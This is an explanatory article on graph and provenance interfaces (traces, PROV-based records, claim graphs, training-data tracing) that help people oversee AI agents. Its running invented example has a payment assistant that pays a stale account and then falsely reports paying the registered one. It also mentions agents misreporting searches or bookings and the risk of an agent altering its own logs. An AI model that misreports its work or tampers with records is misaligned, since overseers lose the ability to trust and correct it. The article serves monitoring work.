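# Visual and graph-based interfaces for overseeing AI systems: memory, provenance and decisions

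## What these interfaces show and what they are meant to catch

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as reading mail, querying databases, running programs and moving money. The people responsible for an agent can rarely read everything it produces, so developers now offer them pictures as well as logs. Many of these pictures are graphs, which consist of nodes that stand for items and edges that stand for relations between pairs of items. An interface may show the steps of an agent's run, the origins of a piece of data, the notes the agent has saved, its written reasoning or the activity inside the model. These interfaces are all meant to expose divergence, a difference between what an AI system does, stores or computes and what its operators or users intended.

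### A payment to the wrong account

In an invented example, a company uses an assistant to pay its suppliers. In February a timber merchant emails its bank details, and the assistant saves a note to pay this merchant at the account ending 4417. In June the merchant changes banks. A clerk enters the new account, ending 9032, in the company's supplier register, but nobody updates the note. In September the merchant sends an invoice. The assistant retrieves its note, looks the merchant up in the register, sends the money to the account ending 4417 and reports that it has paid the merchant's registered account.

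Researchers have built tests around similar cases. In *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026), an assistant has to book a meeting room when a stored note names Room A and a current calendar entry names Room B. Room B is always right. The timber merchant announced its move, but *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies changes that nobody announces, which it calls implicit conflicts. For example, a user who once told an assistant about cycling to work mentions a broken leg months later. The user doesn't mention cycling this time, but the injury makes the stored commute unreliable for the coming weeks. Similarly, the timber merchant might mention in an email that a larger firm has bought it and now handles its accounts. If the merchant doesn't write that 4417 is closed, a person or a system has to infer it.

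### Five places to look

A manager who learns of the missing money can look in five places: the run, the sources, the stated reasoning, the stored memory and the model's internal computation.

The most obvious thing to show is the run, usually recorded as a trace, which is a time-ordered log of the agent's model calls, tool calls, results and messages. OpenAI's *Trace grading* defines a trace in much the same way but includes reasoning steps. The manager can see from the trace that the assistant read the note, queried the register, received 9032 and paid 4417. Traces can reveal wrong actions, skipped checks and final reports that contradict the earlier steps. Here, comparing two lines is enough to show that the claim about a registered account is false. But a trace may not show what happened outside the agent. Anthropic's guidance on testing agents distinguishes the transcript from the outcome,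 which is the final state of the environment. A booking agent may report that a flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. In the supplier case, the outcome is recorded in the bank's ledger. A trace also doesn't record what the company wanted, so if the register lookup had timed out, the September run would look like any routine payment.

The origin of 4417 is a question of provenance, which W3C's web standard *PROV DM* defines as a record of the people, institutions, entities and activities that had a part in producing, influencing or delivering something. A provenance graph records which data, activities and agents produced an item or led to a decision. Its edges are directed, so each has a start and an end. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) points every edge from a dependency to the thing that depends on it, so one arrow would lead from the February email to the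 note and another from the note to the payment. Other designers point their arrows back towards the origin, so a reader who skips the legend can read the sequence in the wrong direction.

Provenance can show that information came from an old or untrustworthy source. It can also reveal what He and Yu call false corroboration. Three saved notes that all give 4417 look like agreement until the graph traces all three to one email. He and Yu count two records as independent only if each goes back to at least one recognised source and they have no such source in common. Provenance doesn't establish whether a source was right. A cryptographic signature establishes who wrote a message, but the writer may still be dishonest or mistaken. The February email would pass every check on its origin, because the merchant sent it and the account number was correct at the time.

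These interfaces can also show the assistant's rationale, the written reasons it gives for an answer, which can reveal a misunderstanding that its actions alone would hide. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) imagine two runs of a fault-finding agent that make the same check on a database server. In one run the agent is working through every layer of the system in turn, while in the other it has spotted a telltale code in the error message. Because the tool calls are identical, only a record of the agent's intent would distinguish the runs. But the agent itself supplies that record, and they concede that it may be a story the agent constructs afterwards. They also mention an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region while its tool call went to Ashburn.

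Comparing a rationale with the trace reveals a mismatch like the Montreal one. It cannot establish faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation or a graph matches the process that produced the behaviour. A rationale can agree with every recorded action and still give the wrong reason for it. Vispute and Kadam defend the use of rationales anyway, because case notes in medicine and written opinions in law are also self-reports, and audits rely on them. The analogy is partly fair, but an auditor can question a doctor about a case note, while a model's answer to a follow-up question is another rationale with the same limitation.

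Agent memory is information an agent stores outside the model's weights (the numerical values set by training) and retrieves for later work. Each entry has a scope, the range in which it should apply, such as one session, project or person. A view of the stored entries offered the clearest chance to catch this error early, because the note was out of date from June to September before it did any harm. Such a view exposes entries that are outdated, false or too wide in scope, but it does not show whether the agent used them. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) measures this gap with an "ignore rate", the share of episodes in which the agent failed to act on the correct value, counting only episodes where the retrieved memory contained it. Agents may also ignore incorrect values, so although a bad note in the store could plausibly explain a bad payment in the ledger, the manager still needs evidence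 that one led to the other.

Both account numbers were in the model's input when it chose 4417, and none of the four places above explains the choice. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) put an obsolete statement beside its correction and observe which one the model uses. They leave open whether the cause is how the model allocates attention, how strong its prior knowledge was or how it selects its output. Settling that would require examining the model's features, which are internal directions or units that are active for a recognisable kind of input or output. One tool for this is the attribution graph, which maps how features contributed to one output on one prompt. It might show that the note influenced the choice more than the register did, but it could not show that the merchant had changed banks, because that happened outside the model.

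### From behaviour to judgement

Whichever of the five a person inspects, the same steps lead from the system's behavior to the person's decision. Software records some of what the system does. One program turns the record into a graph, and another draws the graph, most often as a node-link diagram, with boxes or points for the nodes and lines for the edges. A person then reads the drawing and acts. Any step can fail, and later steps have only the information that reaches them.

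Records of what an agent did can be incomplete. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) joins an agent's trace to independent observations of the machine the agent runs on. Its most portable recorder checks at intervals which processes are running, so it can miss a process that starts and finishes between two checks. If the payment tool launches a small helper program that fills in account numbers from an old file, the helper may not appear in the record, and the manager should not conclude that it never ran. A command logged in the agent's trace, meanwhile, does not prove that the machine executed it.

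When a record is shown as a graph, someone has to decide what an edge means. *From Human-Graph to Agent-Graph Interaction* (Bhowmick, Khan and Choi, 2026) collects the options now in use around agents: a dependency between two subtasks, a flow of information between two tools, a transition between two states or a message between two agents. These all look alike on a screen, and the graph fails its reader when an edge represents a weaker relationship than the reader needs. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) builds a provenance graph that records the reuse of text, not causation. Such a graph would connect the note to the payment because "4417" occurs in both, which in this case is a good lead. It would also connect the payment, by the same kind of edge, to an old invoice with the same digits in its footer.

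Gaps in the record also cause errors in the graph. Wong and Chen's program links a command to a process only if exactly one recorded process fits, and it draws no link when several do. This cautious rule still fails if the recorder missed the true process and captured one other that fits, because the program then links the command to the wrong process.

A graph can mislead its reader by leaving out records that matter. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), a provenance system for workflows that include AI agents, keeps certain classes of record in its database but omits them from the graph to reduce clutter. Every designer of a large graph does something similar, and for most questions the omission does no harm. But if the graph omits memory reads, the September payment appears to have come from the register lookup alone, and the manager checks a register that was right all along.

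Wong and Chen expect readers to take a line from a tool to a process as evidence that the tool caused the process, or at least acted through it. When their program has only inferred a link, they therefore label it as inferred and non-causal. They leave the question of whether readers heed such labels to a future study with human participants.

The last link, from understanding to action, can fail even when the manager has read everything correctly. The manager might recover the money and close the case but leave the note in place, and the October invoice would then go to 4417 as well. More familiar failures at this point are over-trust (accepting the system's output when it is wrong) and under-trust (rejecting it when it is right). Trust calibration is how well a person's acceptance or rejection tracks whether the output is correct. A tidy drawing could plausibly cause either over-trust or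 under-trust.

### Why a drawing might help at all

The classic argument for using diagrams comes from Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*. They call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader could infer everything in each from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. A text and a diagram can therefore contain the same information while one takes much more work to use.

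The difference comes from how items are arranged. Text puts them in a sequence, where each is adjacent only to the next, while a diagram places them on a plane, where each can have any number of neighbours. Larkin and Simon divide the reader's work into search (finding the facts that a rule of inference needs), recognition (noticing that the facts fit the rule) and inference (drawing the conclusion), and ask which of these a diagram makes easier.

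Larkin and Simon's first example, which is about search, is a problem in which two weights hang from ropes over three pulleys. The solver has to find the ratio of the weights, which is five to one, and needs seven inferences whether the problem comes as text or as a diagram. A solver with only a list of statements has to search it repeatedly, because the two ropes that hold the second weight appear far apart. Some rules also require that a weight hang from no other rope, and checking that means going through every item. Larkin and Simon count 138 inspections of items in total. When the same facts are organised by location, the solver moves from a rope to the pulley it runs over and has at most two neighbouring places to try. The count describes a model solver with a simple search strategy, not people, so the direction of the difference matters more than its size.

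Their second example concerns recognition. Two lines cross a pair of parallel lines and each other, and the solver must prove that the resulting triangles are congruent. The given facts mention no triangles or angles. Someone working from the text has to construct them one at a time, whereas someone who draws the four lines can see them on the paper. The formal proof takes four inferences either way. The diagram makes it easier to find related facts and to make small perceptual inferences, such as seeing that one angle faces another, which take very little effort by eye.

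A trace is a list in Larkin and Simon's sense. In the September run, the note might appear at line 30 and the result of the register lookup at line 210, with invoice processing in between. To catch the mismatch, a reader must remember four digits for 180 lines and have some reason to do so. A graph that places the two account numbers side by side, each with an arrow into the payment decision, lets the reader see the mismatch at a glance. A different graph of the same run might have one box per tool call (memory read, register lookup, payment) and hide the account numbers until the reader clicks. It would contain the same information, but the mismatch would be about as hard to find as in the trace.

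Larkin and Simon state explicitly that nothing guarantees that a given diagram groups the facts a task needs, or that the inferences it makes easy are the useful ones. A diagram's usefulness also depends on the reader. A chess expert sees an open file, a run of vacant squares leading towards the opponent's side, where a beginner sees only separate empty squares. A manager who has never worked with provenance graphs may miss patterns in the same way. Scaife and Rogers, in *External Cognition*, later complained that researchers had accumulated work on the benefits of pictures without a clear idea of the cognitive processes behind them, so Larkin and Simon's 1987 argument is better taken as a reason to expect diagrams to help under stated conditions than as a general law.

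The distinction between information and computation also matters when judging an interface. Many graph tools add information that the log did not contain, such as the register, the bank's response or the history of a note. If people then do better, the improvement may come from the extra information, and a well-ordered table with the same contents might have helped them just as much. Only a comparison between displays that contain the same information can isolate the effect of the drawing.

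No single layout suits every question about a run. The graph that puts the two account numbers side by side is poorly suited to showing whether the assistant consulted the register before or after it paid, but a plain timeline shows this immediately. For this reason, *Atlas* (2026), a system for making sense of long agent runs, lets researchers switch between several representations of the same material. It also uses provenance links to connect each item to the decision that produced it and to the goal of the run.

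## Recording where data and decisions came from

The manager asking about the account ending 4417 wants to know which items went into the September payment and what else those items affected. A graph can show this only if software recorded each dependency as it arose, preferably in a vocabulary that other programs can read. One widely adopted vocabulary is PROV, which W3C published as a Recommendation in April 2013.

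### The PROV model

PROV has three kinds of node. An entity, such as an email, a saved note or a payment, is a thing with some fixed aspects. An activity, such as a model call or a database lookup, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. This sense of "agent" is wider than the one in AI because it includes people and organisations, so the clerk who edits the supplier register is an agent in PROV, as is the assistant that pays the merchant.

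Because an entity has "fixed aspects", a thing that changes may need to be recorded as more than one entity. In W3C's example, a car driven from Boston to Cambridge may be two entities, "car in Boston" and "car in Cambridge". Likewise, the merchant's register entry with 4417 and the entry with 9032 are separate entities, and PROV can label the second a revision of the first. If the recorder keeps one node called "register" and overwrites its contents, the manager can no longer see that 4417 was once correct.

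Five relations do most of the work.

| Relation | Runs from and to | In the supplier case |
|---|---|---|
| used | activity to entity | The September model call read the note |
| wasGeneratedBy | entity to activity | A call to the payment tool created the payment |
| wasAssociatedWith | activity to agent | The assistant was responsible for the tool call |
| wasInformedBy | activity to activity | The tool call received something that the model call produced |
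| wasDerivedFrom | entity to entity | The assistant made the note out of the February email |

The arrows run from later things to earlier ones, so a reader who follows them from the payment moves back in time. W3C defines generation as the moment an activity finishes producing an entity, and usage as the moment an activity begins to use one. Before usage, the entity cannot have affected the activity. If the arrows carry these times, the manager can rule out some explanations. If the assistant had looked up the register only after sending the money, the lookup could not have influenced the payment.

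Derivation is a stronger relation than the others. It requires a chain of usage and generation, and the first entity must also have influenced the second. If a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, the activity of painting used the colour and produced the picture, but we wouldn't normally say that the picture derives from that colour. W3C doesn't define when one entity has influenced another and leaves the decision to whoever writes the record. This is a large gap for language models, because a model call uses everything in its prompt, and any item there may have had no influence on the output.

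### What an ordinary log leaves out

A task log of the September run might list, in order, a memory read, a register lookup, a model call and a payment, each with a time and the word "success". Alnasir (2026) points out in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* that a record that task B followed task A does not explain why the workflow chose B instead of C. When a learned model picks the path, he wants the record to contain the model's version, its exact input, its settings, any confidence estimate, the decision rule and the action that followed.

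For the supplier payment, the record would include both account numbers as they appeared in the prompt and the rule for choosing between a stored note and the register. PROV calls such a rule a plan and attaches it to the link between an activity and the agent responsible for it. If the company never told the assistant which source takes priority, there is no plan to record. An interface that shows the plan is missing would point the manager to a cause that a list of completed tasks would not include.

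*PROV-AGENT*, built by researchers at Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories, extends PROV with the parts that AI agents add to a workflow. Many agent frameworks already record prompts and responses, but separately from the record of ordinary data and tasks. *PROV-AGENT* puts both in one graph. The AI agent is a special case of PROV's agent, and each tool execution or model call is an activity. The graph links each model call to the prompt and model it used and to the response it generated, and attributes the response to the AI agent. The model's node holds its name, provider and settings. A wasInformedBy edge connects a tool execution to every model call it relied on.

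The demonstration concerns a metal 3D printer. For each layer, sensor readings go to a physics model, which predicts the results of several possible settings for the next layers. A program scores the predictions, and an agent asks GPT-4o to choose among them. Each choice becomes an input to the next, so an early mistake can propagate through a print that may have thousands of layers. The graph supports queries such as "what was the prompt when the agent made this surprising decision?" and "which later results did this decision affect?" The test ran on a workflow that imitates the printer, because the live link between sensors and simulation was still under development. *PROV-AGENT* reports no measurement of how complete the capture was or whether people found errors faster, so the demonstration shows little more than that the queries can be expressed and answered.

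Capturing the data takes two small additions to the program. A programmer puts a one-line marker above each tool function, which saves the function's inputs and outputs whenever it runs. A wrapper around the language model saves the prompt, the response and the settings. Code without these additions does not appear in the graph. Suppose the company's programmer marks the register lookup and the payment tool but forgets the function that reads the assistant's memory. The text of the note will be inside a recorded prompt, but the note will have no node of its own. Someone tracing the payment back through the graph can then get only as far as the prompt, and can't start at the note to see what it affected.

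### The September payment in ten nodes

With the memory read recorded, the payment fits into a graph of ten nodes: the email, the activity of saving the note, the note, the June register entry, the invoice, the model call, its response, the call to the payment tool, the payment and the assistant. In a simplified form of PROV's notation, with months in place of exact times, the record looks like this:

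```
used(save_note, email)
wasGeneratedBy(note, save_note, February)
wasDerivedFrom(note, email)
wasGeneratedBy(register_entry, -, June)
used(model_call, note)
used(model_call, register_entry)
used(model_call, invoice)
wasGeneratedBy(response, model_call, September)
used(payment_call, response)
wasInformedBy(payment_call, model_call)
wasGeneratedBy(payment, payment_call, September)
wasAssociatedWith(save_note, assistant)
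wasAssociatedWith(model_call, assistant)
wasAssociatedWith(payment_call, assistant)
```

The hyphen marks an activity that nobody recorded, here the clerk's edit. To save space, the graph shows the three items in the prompt as direct inputs to the model call. *PROV-AGENT* would put a prompt node between the items and the call.

The backward query starts at the payment and follows every used and wasGeneratedBy edge until there are none left:

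```
payment → payment_call → response → model_call → note → save_note → email
                                    model_call → register_entry
                                    model_call → invoice
```

The query returns every node except the assistant, so the manager has to filter the result. A sensible filter here keeps only the inputs to the model call that contain an account number for the merchant. That leaves the note, with 4417 from February, and the register entry, with 9032 from June. The payment matches the older number. In a real run with hundreds of nodes, most of the benefit would come from this kind of filter, and someone would have to know what to filter for.

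The forward query reverses the arrows. It starts at the note and collects everything that has the note among its ancestors. Within the ten nodes it finds only the September payment and the steps that led to it, but the company's full record covers other runs as well. Suppose the assistant also read the note in April, to pay an earlier invoice, and again in late September, to write a letter telling the merchant where the money had gone:

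```
note ← model_call (April)          ← response ← payment_call ← payment
note ← model_call (September)      ← response ← payment_call ← payment
note ← model_call (late September) ← response ← letter_call  ← letter
```

The April payment was correct, because 4417 was still the merchant's account. The manager can exclude it by keeping only the responses the model produced after the June register entry. That leaves the misdirected payment and the letter, which also needs correcting. A text search for "4417" would have missed the letter if it mentioned only "your usual account".

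A forward query can easily return too much. If the assistant loads the merchant's note into every prompt, a query from that note returns every decision the assistant has made since February. In the printing workflow, where each decision feeds the next, a query from one faulty layer returns all the layers above it. These results are places to check, and they may far outnumber the places where something went wrong.

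PROV could in principle have caught the error earlier. It has a relation for recording when an entity stops being valid, and it requires every use of the entity to come before then. If the June record had marked the note as invalid, the September read would have broken this rule, and a program checking the record during the run could have stopped the payment. But no person or program detected in June that the clerk's edit affected the note, which would have been necessary for marking it invalid then.

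The graph also doesn't show that the note outweighed the register. Both were in the context, so both correctly have the same kind of edge to the model call. The matching digits suggest that the note influenced the decision. Adding a wasDerivedFrom edge from the payment to the note would present that inference as an observed event, because the new edge would look like all the others. To test the inference, someone would have to change or remove the note and repeat the decision, as methods for causal scoring of memory entries do.

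Readers also need to know who wrote each part of the record. PROV lets a recorder group statements into a named bundle and describe the bundle's origin. W3C illustrates this with two accounts of one document, one from its editors and one from its publisher. The company could put the events captured by its monitoring software in one bundle and the assistant's stated reasons in another, and the interface could draw the two differently. These labels are unreliable if the assistant can write to both bundles. An agent that can run commands on the machine where its log is stored may be able to alter the log, accidentally or deliberately, so the recorder should keep its copy where the agent cannot write.

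The ten nodes also contain a supplier's correspondence and bank details. Alnasir warns that simple data policies cover only the raw input and the final output and miss the material in between, which here includes the note and the prompt. He argues that rules on access, retention and transfer should extend to this derived material. One precaution, used in W3C's own worked example, is for the graph to refer to restricted emails only by their identifiers. In the supplier case, this would keep account numbers off the screen but also hide the mismatch from any reviewer without access to the underlying items. If the merchant asks the company to erase the February email, the forward query can find the notes and prompts made from it, but legal duties to keep logs may limit what the company can remove.

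### Starting from a claim

A reviewer often starts from a statement the assistant made rather than from a payment. Here, the assistant reported that it had paid the merchant's registered account, and the manager wants to know what evidence supports that. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system for this kind of review. It runs alongside a coding agent and turns the session into a graph that links each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it.

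The graph has three layers. The bottom layer holds trace records, which preserve the session's messages, tool calls and results. The middle layer groups records into units that a person can inspect, such as a command together with its output, and gives files, plots and tables their own nodes. The top layer groups those units into phases of work: context, plan, inspect, execute, validate and claim. Six types of edge connect the nodes. A requirement *frames* the work that follows, an action *uses* or *produces* a file, a result *informs* a later step, a change is *checked_by* a test, and evidence *supports* a claim. Unlike PROV's arrows, these edges run forward in time.

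Some layers of the graph are more trustworthy than others. An ordinary program copies the session transcript unchanged and sorts its rows into trace records. It also lists rows it does not recognise, so that they do not silently disappear. The transcript matters because the agent software's own event notifications may miss some kinds of tool use. Everything above the trace records comes from a tracer agent, a second AI system that groups the records and decides which edges to draw. Kim and colleagues warn that its choices can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong". Even the link between a command and the file it wrote is the tracer's inference from the command's text. The interface therefore lets a reviewer open the source records behind any node and the log of how the tracer built the graph.

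Some earlier systems depend on the working agent to report its own steps. LEDGER avoids this weakness by reading records that the session produces anyway, although the agent's messages within those records are still self-reports.

The supplier case also shows that none of the six edge types can represent contradiction. The assistant looked the merchant up in the register before making its claim, so a tracer might well draw a *supports* edge from the lookup to the claim, even though the lookup returned 9032, which contradicts the claim. A manager who saw the claim marked as supported might not open the underlying record.

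Two case studies show what such a graph can add. In one, an agent analysed hourly air-quality data. Its first script failed because an optional software package was not installed. The graph connected this failure to the repair, the successful second run, and the tables and plot behind the reported daily pattern. In the other, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how existing functions handle missing nodes, added a guard and ran a second set of tests. Its final message mentioned one passing test run, but the graph showed which run had tested which behaviour. A reviewer who read only the finished code could not have told the original design from the later repair. Both examples are demonstrations by the system's developers. Kim and colleagues did not measure how many edges were correct, and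 they leave to future work whether the tracer would build the same graph twice from the same session.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) links an AI model's answers about scientific papers to the claims in those papers. Before anyone asks a question, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads each paper paragraph by paragraph and lists its claims, each of which must be understandable and checkable on its own. A second program compares each claim with the paper's sentences and attaches those that score above 0.75 for similarity in meaning. When a user asks a question, one model writes the answer and another splits it into claims and evidence. The system shortlists the paper claims relevant to the question, and a language model pairs them with answer claims that mean the same thing. If a piece of evidence in the answer scores below 0.55 against the papers' evidence, the system flags it as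 possibly unsupported.

Each of those links is an inference, and the researchers tuned the 0.55 threshold on five examples. They kept it permissive to avoid overwhelming users with warnings. The underlying structure is a graph, but the interface displays it as linked cards and highlighted text, with a separate list of relevant claims that the answer left out.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested the extraction step on two sets of 50 texts. Precision is the share of extracted claims that match a claim in the reference list, and recall is the share of reference claims that the system found. On paragraphs from research papers, precision was 0.69 and recall was 0.62. On biomedical abstracts, where people had marked the claims, precision was 0.63 and recall was 0.88. The true precision is probably higher, because neither reference list was exhaustive and most of the unmatched claims proved valid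 on inspection. The low recall in the first set is hard to interpret because an older language model had written the reference claims. Neither test covered the step that pairs claims in an answer with claims in papers, which users depend on to decide whether the answer has support.

They then asked 26 researchers at NASA to edit two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary source citations. Trust in the language model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.015). Behaviour hardly moved. The study measured reliance by how much of the draft survived editing:

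$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{words inserted, deleted or replaced}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

A score of 1 means the participant changed nothing of substance. The average was 0.73 with citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference that chance could easily explain. Confidence in the edited text did not differ significantly either. Participants rated PaperTrail less usable (4.48 against 5.05, p = 0.026).

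Several features of the study make the gap between trust and behaviour hard to explain. More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure, as they had about twenty minutes per task and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. The results exclude another 12 people who finished the study, some of them because delays had kept them from engaging with the information. The measure of reliance also can't distinguish between participants who left a sentence alone out of laziness, because it was correct, or because PaperTrail had raised no warning about it, and nobody assessed the quality of the edited texts. The warnings were ambiguous too, since "unsupported" could mean that the model had invented something or that the four papers in the collection didn't cover it. The study does show that people can become more suspicious of a model without doing anything differently,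 but it offers no evidence on whether drawing the links as a graph would have helped.

### Matching output to training data

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's outputs back to the text the model learned from, which neither a run's record nor a set of source papers covers. It does this for OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. The system looks for stretches of a response that appear word for word in that data, which for the largest model contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

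Scanning so much text for every response would be too slow, so the system sorts every position in the training data in advance, alphabetically by the text that follows it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to one another, like dictionary words with the same first letters, and one lookup finds the longest match that begins at a given position in the response. The system keeps the matches made up of the rarest combinations of tokens, about one for every twenty tokens of response, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlapping matches and ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary resembles that of the whole conversation. On 98 conversations with responses averaging 458 tokens, search and retrieval took an average of 4.46 seconds.

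A match shows that the exact words were in the training data and lets the reader see them in context. For example, when OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the user can open a document with the same phrase and usually find the original web page's address. The documents are only moderately relevant. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o gave the top document an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50. Its ratings in an earlier round broadly agreed with a human expert's.

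A match does not establish that the document caused the output. Liu and colleagues say so, and add that users should not treat the documents as citations or supporting evidence. A common phrase may occur in thousands of documents, of which the system displays ten at random, and the model might have produced the same words without those ten in its training data. Finding out would mean retraining the model without them or estimating the effect mathematically. Influence functions can provide such an estimate, but they require too much computation for trillions of tokens. Liu and colleagues think that documents with overlapping text are likely to have influenced the output, which is a reasonable basis for choosing where to look first.

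The absence of a match is just as inconclusive. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts an exact match, breaking a long passage into short fragments that many programs share, so the true source ranks lower. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranks. It outperformed that method on passages of seven tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable.

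Matches may also fall in parts of the response that matter little to a reviewer. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the method to OLMo's answers to moral questions and found 86 per cent of the copied tokens in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 per cent in its explanation and about 1 per cent in the decision itself. Length may explain part of this imbalance, because a short decision has little room for copied text. But a reviewer who wants to know why the model reached its decision will still find mostly matches for the surrounding text.

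The method requires access to a model's full training data, so outside reviewers cannot use it on most commercial systems. It also makes copyrighted text, personal information and other content easier to find among the billions of documents in that data.

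## Finding out what an agent did from a graph of its run

A provenance query starts from something the reviewer already suspects, such as the account number 4417. Often, though, the reviewer has no particular suspicion and only wants to know what the agent did. The trace contains the answer, but it is long. Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026), in *Graphectory Viewer*, counted an average of 35,664 lines per trace across 3,973 runs by programming agents. Their tool turns the average run into a graph of about 35 nodes and 50 edges. Some of the rules for converting a trace into a graph determine which mistakes a reviewer can still see.

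### From log to graph

The program first splits the log into events. One step can contain several events, because an agent can chain commands, such as moving to a folder and running a test there. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced the viewer's Graphectory format in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*. They split each chained step into separate commands, because a test repeated in two otherwise different steps is hard to spot.

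The program also needs a rule for what becomes a node. Graphectory makes nodes only for actions. It leaves out the model's written reasoning because every action follows some reasoning and the passages are hard to tell apart. *AgentGraph*, by Wu, Cho and colleagues, uses six fixed types of node: agent, task, tool, input, output and human. In the supplier case, the invoice would be an input, the payment a task, and the final message an output sent to a human.

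Graphectory then merges repeated actions, which are those with the same type and arguments. If an agent reads the same file twice, the second reading adds no node, and the existing node records the new step's number, outcome and observation. Merging makes the graphs about 15 per cent smaller on average, a small part of the reduction from 35,664 lines. Nearly all of the reduction comes from hiding text behind nodes that a reviewer can click.

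Edges can stand for order, data flow or delegation. Graphectory's main edges show order and carry step numbers. Other edges run from folders to the files and blocks of code inside them, so a reviewer can see how an agent moved through a project. AgentGraph uses *next* for order. Its data-flow relations show that an input is *consumed_by* an agent, a task *produces* an output, and the output *delivers_to* a human. *Assigned_to* and *subtask_of* describe delegation, and *intervenes* marks a correction by a person or another agent.

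Finally, the program lays out the graph and colours it. Graphectory colours actions by phase, which in programming tasks are finding the fault, patching it and validating the patch. The same command can belong to different phases. For example, a test counts as finding the fault if it runs before the first edit and as validation if it runs after one. Graphectory infers the phase from the test's position in the run and a few facts about the files involved, so the colour is a guess at the test's purpose.

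Some of these decisions need interpretation, which some tools leave to rules and others to a model. *AgentSeer* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed set of rules to convert recorded events into nodes, so the same events should always give the same graph. AgentGraph uses a language model. It cuts a long trace into overlapping windows, extracts a small graph from each and merges the results. A validator then checks every node and relation against the permitted types. It would reject a *uses* relation from a tool to a human, but it would accept one from the assistant to a tool even if the assistant never used that tool.

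AgentGraph guards against such errors by linking each node and edge to the trace lines that support it. Reviewers can click a button to open those lines and check anything in the graph, but the links don't help them find edges that the model failed to extract.

### Twelve steps of the September run

A short version of the supplier run shows the effect of merging. In this version, the supplier register responds slowly, and the assistant drafts an email asking the merchant which account to use.

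```
 1  read_invoice(T-118)       amount due
 2  read_memory(merchant)     4417
 3  draft_email(merchant)     "please confirm your account"
 4  look_up(merchant)         timed out
 5  check_status(register)    busy
 6  look_up(merchant)         timed out
 7  check_status(register)    busy
 8  look_up(merchant)         9032
 9  read_invoice(T-118)       amount due
10  pay(4417)                 sent
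11  save_receipt(T-118)       saved
12  report(merchant)          "paid the registered account"
```

Merging by action and argument leaves eight nodes. The numbers in brackets are the steps each node represents, and the arrows show order:

```
read_invoice [1, 9] → read_memory [2] → draft_email [3] → look_up [4, 6, 8]
look_up → check_status [5, 7] → look_up            (twice)
look_up → read_invoice → pay [10] → save_receipt [11] → report [12]
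```

The retries now form a loop between two nodes. They are easy to spot in a list of twelve lines, but in a long trace the repetitions may be hundreds of lines apart. Liu and colleagues define a loop count as the number of times an agent repeats an earlier action. Of the four repeats here, three come from the retries and one is the second reading of the invoice, which the assistant needed for the amount.

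The abandoned plan is the email, which the assistant drafted but never sent. Merging does not expose it, because *draft_email* has one arrow in and one arrow out in the order graph, just like *read_memory*. It stands out only when the program adds edges for data flow, where the node is a dead end because no later step uses the draft. The receipt and the final report are also dead ends, and nothing is wrong with them, so a reviewer has to know that a later step normally uses a draft.

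Merging steps can also hide their individual results. The *look_up* node contains two timeouts and one successful answer, but the interface has to show all three in one colour. If any failure turns the node red, the manager may wrongly conclude that the register never responded and that the assistant sensibly fell back on its note. In fact, step 8 returned 9032. Jyu and colleagues provide a separate tab for each step in a merged node, so the manager can find this number by opening the third tab.

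Because the merging rule ignores results, it can also combine actions that had different effects. If a long run had spanned the clerk's edit in June, lookups that returned 4417 and 9032 would share one node. The rule also separates nearly identical actions when their arguments differ slightly. In one run that Liu and colleagues describe, an agent viewed lines 2820 to 2850 of a file, then 2827 to 2850, then 2827 to 2900. The rule treats these as three different actions that form no loop, although the agent was rereading nearly the same text. Liu and colleagues define a separate pattern for overlapping views.

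The harmless loop is the most noticeable shape in the merged graph. The node for the payment to the wrong account is on a straight stretch and looks like its neighbours.

### Loops and missing steps across many runs

Liu and colleagues tested how much such shapes reveal by analysing 4,000 attempts to repair real software faults. They ran two programming agents with each of four models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, on the same 500 faults. Failed attempts generally had larger graphs with more repetition. In the worst example, an agent made 183 unsuccessful edits to one file until it reached its cost limit.

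However, repetition was a poor sign of failure for agents using Claude Sonnet 4. These agents kept testing their patches even when they had succeeded, so their successful runs also had complicated graphs. The researchers inspected a sample of flagged patterns by hand and found that none from the validation phase was a real inefficiency. As a partial remedy, they look at the last action before an agent returns to an earlier phase. If that action failed, the return suggests trouble; otherwise, it is probably ordinary work.

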